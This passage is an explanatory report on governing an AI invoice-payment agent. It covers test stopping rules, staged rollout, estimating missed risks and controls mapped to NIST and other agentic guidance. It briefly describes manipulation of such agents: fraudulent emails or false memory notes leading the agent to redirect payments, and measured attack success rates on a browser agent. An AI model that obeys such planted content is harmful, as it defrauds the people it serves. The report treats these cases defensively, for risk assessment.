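They should agree on two stopping rules beforehand. Under the safety rule, testing stops at once if the agent reaches real money, real suppliers or anything else outside the test copy. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but they advise using AI systems as attackers only where actions beyond the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The discovery rule sets when to stop looking for new kinds of failure, for example after three sessions in a row have found none.

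If an agent handles n independent test cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 200 cases without a failure, that limit is 1.5%. For an agent that processes a thousand invoices a month, this would allow up to 15 failures. The limit applies only if the real invoices resemble the test cases.

### Staged trials

Real users do things that testers don't think of, so a company can learn more by releasing an agent gradually. Anthropic first offered Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before opening the agent to all paying users. When the trial began in August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks had succeeded in 23.6% of its 123 test cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Starting with a small group therefore limited a danger that the company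 had already measured. Anthropic didn't describe in its reply to NIST which new risks the trial revealed, so the example is more useful as a model for staging a release than as evidence of how much a trial can discover.

The invoice agent could start by drafting payments that the clerk makes by hand. Every draft the clerk changes is a near-miss worth recording. The agent could then pay known suppliers up to $500, and later up to its full limit. The company should move to the next stage only after a set number of invoices, not on a fixed date, because a trial with few invoices may prove little. It should go back a stage if the agent causes a serious event.

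### Estimating how many risks remain

A company that looks for risks will also want to know how many it has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they can't see all the animals they want to count, and they use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the total. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later, a second catch of 50 fish includes 10 with marks. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which gives an estimate of 500.

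Software engineers adapted it to estimate how many defects their inspections had missed, with inspectors in place of catches. A company can do the same with two teams that look for unmapped risks separately. Suppose one team finds 8 unmapped risks in the invoice agent, the other finds 7, and 4 are common to both. The second team found half of the first team's risks. If it also found half of all the unmapped risks, then its 7 are half of the total:

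estimated total = 8 × 7 ÷ 4 = 14

Together the teams found 8 + 7 − 4 = 11 different risks, so about 3 remain.

This simple formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer if the teams have nothing in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

estimated total = (8 + 1) × (7 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 13.4

That leaves between 2 and 3 risks undiscovered, but the uncertainty is large. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate gives (9 × 8 × 4 × 3) ÷ (5² × 6) = 5.76, so the standard error is 2.4. An approximate 95% range for the total is 8.7 to 18.1. The teams have already found 11, so anywhere from none to about 7 could remain.

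The result also depends heavily on how many risks the teams have in common.

| Risks found by both teams | Different risks found | Chapman's estimate of the total | Estimated number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

One disputed match can therefore change the estimated remainder from 1 to 2.4, or from 2.4 to 5. If one team writes "a forged email changes bank details" and the other writes "the agent trusts false supplier letters", a third person should decide whether these are the same risk before anyone calculates the estimate.

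### When the estimate is wrong

The method relies on four assumptions:

- The set of risks stays the same during both searches. If the agent gets a new tool between them, the teams are examining different systems.
- The teams work independently. If they share notes, they will have more risks in common and the estimate will be too low.
- All the risks are about equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, the estimate will again be too low.
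- The teams list only real risks and match them correctly. False entries that only one team lists make the estimate too high.

The second and third assumptions fail when both teams work from the same threat list. Suppose the agent has 14 unmapped risks, 9 of them on the list. Each team finds 6 of those 9, with 4 in common, and neither looks beyond the list. The simple estimate is 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9. The teams have found 8 different risks, so only 1 seems to remain, when the true number is 6. The calculation estimates only the number of unmapped risks on the list, because neither team could have found the other 5.

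Giving the teams completely different jobs can cause the opposite error. If one looks only for attacks and the other only for accidents, they will find few of the same risks, and the estimate will be too high even if together they have found nearly every risk. It is better to give both teams the same broad task and the same access to the agent, but choose people with different backgrounds and keep the teams apart until both have finished.

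Evidence from software inspections supports using the method cautiously. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared estimates with the known number of defects in real inspections. When there were too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) was more positive about using only two inspectors. It found that a version that allows for differences in the inspectors' ability led to better decisions about whether to repeat an inspection than a policy of never repeating one. But it used simulations, in which the researchers control how far the assumptions hold, so the results from real inspections deserve more weight.

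Briand and colleagues recommended a version called the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Capture–recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations also recommended it. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of different risks found and adds a share of those that only one person found. With four people working separately, that share is three quarters. If they find 11 different risks, 5 of them found by only one person, the estimate is 11 + 5 × 3 ÷ 4 = 14.75. A company that can spare four people for separate searches should probably use this method instead of two teams.

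Software defects are also easier to count than risks, because a programmer can usually confirm a defect by pointing to a line of code. An estimate for an agent is therefore likely to be less accurate than one for a program, and the company should treat it as a rough minimum. It also doesn't show how severe the remaining risks are.

The coverage calculation needs the total number of risks, so even a rough estimate helps. In the earlier example, 26 named risks and 14 unmapped ones gave a framework coverage of 65%. With 11 to 18 unmapped risks, the total is 37 to 44 and coverage is 59% to 70%. The company should report that range instead of the single figure, along with how the teams worked and whether they had seen the same lists.

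## Choosing interim reference documents and keeping the analysis current

Once a company knows which risks its framework misses, it needs to record them until an official document covers its agents. It can do this in an interim baseline, a dated reference list that it assembles from several sources. The baseline includes only the risks that the framework doesn't name, so the company still uses AI RMF 1.0 for the rest. For the invoice agent, the baseline would start with the 11 unmapped risks that the two search teams found between them.

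### What goes into an entry

An entry starts with the risk, written as one sentence with a cause, an action and a harm. It then records the source, the source's status and date, an owner, a control, a test and a review date.

The status has four possible values. "Final" means the publisher has finished the text, even if following it is voluntary. "Draft" means the text may change, so the entry has to cite the exact version. A "community list" comes from volunteers or an industry group and has no official standing. An "own finding" comes from the company's incidents, tests or hazard analysis.

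A source's status shows how far a company can rely on it in a contract or dispute, but doesn't indicate how serious the risk is. A company's own finding has no outside authority, but it concerns the agent the company actually runs. The company should therefore decide what to fix first by severity, regardless of status.

The control and the test need separate fields, because a strong control that nobody has tested offers little assurance. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue that the planned overlays for agents will draw on, similarly distinguishes functionality (how strong a safeguard is) from assurance (how much confidence anyone can have in it).

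The three entries below cover severe risks of the invoice agent. Their sources are the OWASP list, the company's own STPA, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Centre wrote with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Field | Redirected payment | Fictitious supplier | Split bill |
|---|---|---|---|
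| Risk | A fraudster's email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the company pays the wrong account | A fraudulent invoice leads the agent to add a supplier that doesn't exist, and the company pays it | A fraudster splits a false bill for $99,000 into ten invoices of $9,900, and the agent pays them all without approval |
| Source | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on redirected goals | *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, on broad access | The company's STPA of the agent |
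| Status | Community list | Final, voluntary | Own finding |
| Date of source | December 2025 | July 2026 (Canadian edition) | November 2026 |
| Owner | Finance manager | Head of IT | Finance manager |
| Control | The ledger rejects new bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier on the number already on file. No agent account can record the call. | The agent's ledger account loses the right to add suppliers | The payment system holds any payment that would take the agent's total for one supplier above $10,000 in 30 days, until the finance manager approves it |
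| Test | In a test copy, use the agent's account to attempt the change by every available route. All attempts must fail. | In a test copy, use the agent's account to add a supplier. The ledger must refuse. | In a test copy, submit the ten invoices. The system must pay one and hold nine. |
| Review by | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

All three controls work outside the model, which keeps the tests short. A ledger with a fixed rule gives the same result every time, so a few attempts by each route are enough. If the company relied on the model to recognise fraudulent emails, it would need hundreds of test cases and would still have to account for the model's failure rate.

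Under the limit on split bills, an honest supplier that bills $40,000 a month would need the manager's approval for most of its payments, so the company might set a higher limit for suppliers it has known for years. The limit also wouldn't stop a patient fraudster from collecting $9,900 every month. An entry should record known weaknesses like this one next to the control, or the next reader will assume that the problem is solved.

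### What the candidate documents add

Of the documents written for agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* is probably the best starting point for an ordinary company. The document, from six agencies, groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. It covers risks from the agent's own behaviour as well as from attacks, and its scope includes the tools and data sources connected to the model.

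Their advice is also unusually strict. Organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The invoice agent handles bank details and can spend $10,000 at a time, so on a plain reading the company shouldn't run it in its present form. An analyst using only AI RMF 1.0 would probably not reach that conclusion, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

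The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping steps that add little value. An ordinary program that matches invoices to purchase orders might resolve most supplier queries without an agent. Analysts rarely consider this possibility in a gap analysis because they take the system as given.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is more useful on responsibility. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before deployment, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users work with agents responsibly. A company could use it to decide whether the clerk, the finance manager or the vendor is responsible for a wrong payment.

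Two other documents adapt NIST's framework directly. The agentic profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, arranges its advice under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so an analyst who already has a table of AI RMF 1.0 clauses can add rows from it without rearranging anything. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a draft agentic profile with a similar aim, but it is AI-assisted and unofficial. An analyst can use it as a source of questions, but should check each one against another source and shouldn't cite the draft as the Alliance's position.

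NIST's own material for agents is less complete. The preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (NIST, 2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0). It has three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The first is the most relevant to a company's own agent. If an analyst scores all three together, a good result for the company's spam filter could make the overall score a poor measure of the agent's security.

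The planned control overlays for agents should eventually be the easiest documents to audit, but NIST has not yet published a draft. The project focuses on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A split bill doesn't obviously threaten any of these, since every record stays correct and every payment is within the agent's permissions. The company may therefore still need to cover some business risks in its own baseline after the overlays are finished.

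In the meantime, a company can build its own small overlay. Removing the agent's right to add suppliers applies control AC-6, least privilege. Barring agent accounts from confirming changes of bank details applies AC-5, separation of duties. Citing these numbers gives an auditor a familiar control to test. In the catalogue, "SI" stands for system and information integrity, not super intelligence, so SI-4 covers system monitoring.

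NIST is seeking public comment on the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0. The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions, which suggests that the structure will be familiar, but the subcategories and their numbers may have changed. The draft also may not cover agents any better than AI RMF 1.0 did, so an analyst should run the four-class coverage check on its text with the same six agent risks before using it as a reference document. Delegation between agents is a good risk to start with, because AI RMF 1.0 had no clause for it.

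| Document | Publisher | Status | What it adds for agents | Can an auditor test against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | NIST | Draft, December 2026 | Needs a coverage check before use | Only provisionally, while the text can change |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Cybersecurity priorities for AI systems in general | Partly, once the company turns outcomes into questions |
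| SP 800-53 control overlays for agents | NIST | Planned, no draft | Separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents | Not yet, but the underlying controls are final |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI* | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and partners | Published guidance, voluntary | Five groups of risks, with strict advice on access and tasks | Partly. Permissions are easy to check, but the company has to define "low-risk" |
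| Framework for agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Published guidance, voluntary | Limits on agents, and who is accountable for them | Partly, with tests that the company writes |
| Agentic profile | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley | Published academic guidance | Advice on agents under the four NIST functions | Partly, with tests that the company writes |
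| Draft agentic profile | Cloud Security Alliance | AI-assisted and unofficial | Suggested additions to the NIST framework | Not as a recognised standard |

For the invoice agent, it would be sensible to keep AI RMF 1.0 as the named framework, take access limits from *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, and use the SP 800-53 catalogue to word the technical controls. The ten incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA can cover incidents, from preparation and detection through response and recovery to reporting. They cite CSF 2.0 throughout, so a company with an existing cybersecurity programme can attach them to work it already does. Using all seven documents in the table would mostly produce duplicate rows.

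### Adopting a draft early or waiting

A company that adopts a draft may have to redo the work when the final text comes out. If it waits, its agent runs without the control. The two costs can be compared roughly. Adopting early is cheaper when

p × r < m × q × L

where p is the chance that the final text forces the company to redo the work, r is the cost of redoing it, m is the number of months until the final text, q is the monthly chance of a loss that the control would prevent, and L is the size of that loss. The cost of building the control in the first place drops out, because the company pays it either way.

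Suppose a draft calls for a hold on payments to new accounts. The company puts p at 40% and r at $2,000, so the expected cost of rework is $800. The final text is ten months away, as it was for AI RMF 1.0 after its first draft, and each month without the hold carries a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 10 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $5,000. This is more than the expected cost of rework, so the company should build the hold now.

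The opposite decision could be right for a draft that calls for a particular agent identity scheme. Replacing such a scheme might cost $40,000, and with several suppliers promoting rival designs, the chance of a change might be 60%. The expected rework cost is then $24,000, well above the same $5,000. The company would do better to wait for the final text and reduce the risk more simply, for instance by lowering the agent's payment limit.

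These numbers are invented, and real estimates would also be guesses, especially for q. The comparison is still useful because the answer often doesn't depend on precise figures. In the payment example, q would have to fall below 0.16% a month before waiting became cheaper.

The legal argument that a voluntary NIST standard could become a benchmark for reasonable care also applies to drafts. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* makes this prediction about the draft Cyber AI Profile, although law firms have a commercial interest in such predictions because they sell compliance advice. A company that had read a public warning about a risk and done nothing would be in an awkward position even if the warning was a draft.

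A company can adopt parts of a draft before it is final. It can start using the list of risks immediately, since the risks exist however the final text words them, along with any controls that are easy to reverse. It should wait to renumber its policies, write the draft into contracts or tell customers that it conforms, because all of these depend on wording that may change.

A draft also gives companies a chance to improve the final text. NIST is taking comments on both its attack taxonomy and the successor framework. A company whose own search found a risk that a draft omits could submit the one-sentence description from its baseline, which takes almost no effort.

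### Moving from AI RMF 1.0 to its successor

When the successor becomes final, the company will want to reuse as much of its old analysis as it can. The usual tool is a crosswalk between the two versions. It works best in this order:

1. Freeze the old analysis, with its version, date, scores and evidence.
2. Read each old clause beside its closest match in the new version, and record how the two are related.
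3. Decide what happens to the old evidence, using the table below.
4. Check each entry in the interim baseline against the new text. An entry can move out of the baseline once a clause names the risk and the company has a row for it.
5. Score the agent against both versions once, on the same date.

| How the new clause compares | What to do with the old evidence |
|---|---|
| It asks for the same thing, or less | Keep the evidence if it is still current |
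| It asks for more | Keep the evidence for the shared part, and write a question for the rest |
| It overlaps, but each clause has something the other lacks | The same, and decide whether to keep the part that the new version dropped |
| An old clause has no match | Keep the control unless the risk has gone |
| A new clause has no match | Add a row and score it from the beginning |

For example, the new version might have a clause, invented here, under which organisations "define, document and test human oversight before deployment". Map 3.5 of AI RMF 1.0 calls for an organisation to define, assess and document its oversight, but doesn't set a time for the assessment. The company's oversight policy would carry over. Its planned test with ten faulty payments would come too late to meet the new clause, because the agent had already been running for months. The row would need a new question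 about the next agent.

Old clauses with no match in the new version need particular care. If NIST removes references to misinformation from the framework, as the White House has told it to, a customer-service agent could still mislead customers, so the company's reason for having a control against this would not change.

Scoring twice in the last step shows how much of the score change comes from the new document alone. Next year's change in the new score will then reflect the company's own work.

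Some official help exists for this kind of matching, mostly for cybersecurity. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced the final version of a short guide to informative references, which are published links between outcomes in CSF 2.0 and related parts of other documents. Users can download the links or look them up in an online tool. The guide also gives examples of AI tools that help with reference data, provided users keep evaluating and improving them. If a language model drafts the crosswalk, a person still has to read both clauses in every row.

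Even a perfect crosswalk can't include a risk that neither document names, because every row starts from a clause in one of the two. Suppose AI RMF 1.0 names 26 of the invoice agent's 40 risks, a newer document names 36, and 25 appear in both. Together they name 37, so the crosswalk would miss the other three.

| Where the risk appears | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| In both documents | 25 |
| Only in the older one | 1 |
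| Only in the newer one | 11 |
| In neither | 3 |

The crosswalk can show at most 37 risks, so an analyst could fill in every row correctly and still miss three. If the analyst keeps only the matching rows because their evidence already exists, the number falls to 25, fewer than the old framework lists by itself.

Matching through a third document makes this worse. A company might link AI RMF 1.0 to CSF 2.0, and CSF 2.0 to a customer's questionnaire. Any risk missing from CSF 2.0 is then lost, even if it appears in both of the other documents. The interim baseline partly fixes this because its entries come from the agent as well as from other documents, so the analyst should check the baseline against the new framework's text directly, not through the crosswalk.

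### When to repeat the analysis

For an agent, it is better to repeat the affected part of the gap analysis when something happens that could make it wrong than to wait for a yearly review. Yearly reviews suit systems that change about once a year.

| Trigger | What to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | The inventory entry, the control diagram and every row about what the agent can now do | The invoice agent gets access to the payroll system |
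| A new model | Every test whose result depended on the model's behaviour | The vendor replaces the model overnight |
| An incident or near-miss that fits no entry | A new entry, plus a search for other actions with the same cause | The payment system times out, and the agent pays the same invoice twice |
| A new publication | Entries that cite an earlier version, and any risk that is missing from the baseline | NIST publishes the final Cyber AI Profile |

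This works only if the company notices the trigger. Permission changes are the easiest to notice, because the head of IT can hold a change until the agent's owner has marked the rows it affects. A new model is harder to spot when the agent runs on a vendor's servers. The contract can require the vendor to give notice, and the company can set an alert for changes to the model version in its own logs.

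After an incident, the agent should normally stay off until the review is done. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. For the double payment, this would mean showing in a test copy that a second payment for the same invoice now fails. The practices also include validating the monitoring. If a supplier reported the double payment before the company's alert went off, the alert needs fixing too.

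Reopening the analysis for every new publication would take up nearly all of the analyst's time, so the analyst should do so only when a document names a risk that the baseline lacks or changes a source that an entry cites. The October 2026 update to the overlays page would fail this test, because NIST changed the project's name and stated that it had not altered earlier publications. A draft overlay for single agents would pass, as would the planned update to NIST's general guidelines on incident response.

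Triggered reviews don't necessarily take more work than a yearly review. Suppose the company changes its agent every week, but only six changes a year affect its model, tools or permissions, and each of those reopens four of the 40 rows. That makes 24 row reviews a year, compared with 40 for a full annual review, and each happens soon after the change. A year with many incidents would rightly require more reviews.

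Each entry has a review date in case nobody notices a trigger. The date should depend on how quickly the entry is likely to become outdated. An entry based on a draft might be reviewed just after the next version is due, while an entry for a fixed rule can wait longer. Companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 will still have annual audits, and the record of triggers gives the auditor better evidence of review than a new date on the document's cover.

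### How a board or auditor should read the result

The result of the analysis should reach the board as three separate items. For the invoice agent, after the company has put the three controls in place and tested them, the report might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Framework score | 92% against AI RMF 1.0 (24 of the 26 risks it names are under control) |
| Estimated framework coverage | 59% to 70% of the agent's risks |
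| Unmapped risks | 11 found, of which 3 have a tested control. One of the other 8 is severe (a false note in the agent's memory). Up to about 7 more may remain undiscovered. |

Multiplying the score by the coverage to get a single figure would be misleading, because the score comes from evidence about each control, while coverage depends on a rough estimate of how many risks exist. The figure would also hide changes from one year to the next. When a company moves to a better framework, its score usually falls and its coverage rises, so the product of the two might hardly change.

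Reporting the score alone creates a bad incentive, because the easiest way to raise it is to choose a reference document that names fewer risks. If the report also shows the document's coverage, directors can tell when the score has risen for this reason.

Directors should probably read the table from the bottom, starting with severe risks that have no tested control. Each one calls for a decision, such as paying for a control, reducing the agent's permissions or accepting the risk in writing. The coverage range shows how much the company may still not know. The framework score is the least urgent of the three, although customers and regulators will often ask for it first.

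A board also can't see from percentages how much money is at stake. The draft guidance described in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. For the split bill, the company could report that a fraudster using one supplier's name could have taken $99,000 within days, and that the new limit reduces this to $9,900 in any 30 days unless the manager approves more. A director can weigh those figures against the cost of the control without any knowledge of AI agents.

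An auditor can give a different level of assurance for each item. The auditor can examine and retest the evidence behind the framework score. Nobody can confirm the coverage estimate this way because the full list of risks is unknown, but the auditor can check the method: whether two people classified the clauses, whether the search teams worked separately, and whether the company reported a range. For the unmapped risks, the auditor can rerun the baseline tests and compare the agent's current permissions with those in the inventory. Bank examiners may look at similar material, because the OCC's framework covers auditability, independent challenge and reporting.

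The auditor should give no weight to a company's claim that it meets 100% of its interim baseline, because the company wrote the baseline itself and both search teams may have missed risks.

### Whether the baseline will go stale too

The baseline is one more list that will go out of date, just as AI RMF 1.0 did. Agents change faster than most companies update their documents, and no staff are dedicated to the baseline. If nobody at a company maintains it, the list could do harm by reassuring people about an agent that has since changed.

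The baseline has some advantages over a published framework. The finance manager can change an entry in an afternoon, without a comment period or the agreement of other companies. Each entry also lists the facts it depends on, so anyone can see when it has expired. The company can also calculate how much of the baseline is out of date. If 3 of the 11 entries are past their review date or were last tested before the latest model change, the figure is 27%, and it belongs in the report to the board.

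Controls can also outlast the list that led to them. If the company forgets the baseline for a year, the ledger will still reject unconfirmed bank details, as long as nobody has changed the rule. A sentence in a policy or an instruction to the model is much easier to lose. This is another reason to build a few controls outside the model before trying to complete the list.

A small firm may not be able to keep even 11 entries current. It could limit the baseline to the four severe risks and add a fifth only if an incident makes one necessary. If that is still too much, the firm has more reason to follow the advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* to keep agents to low-risk tasks. The invoice agent could go back to drafting payments for the clerk to make by hand. Most of the severe entries would then depend on a person's check, and the firm would have far less to keep up to date.
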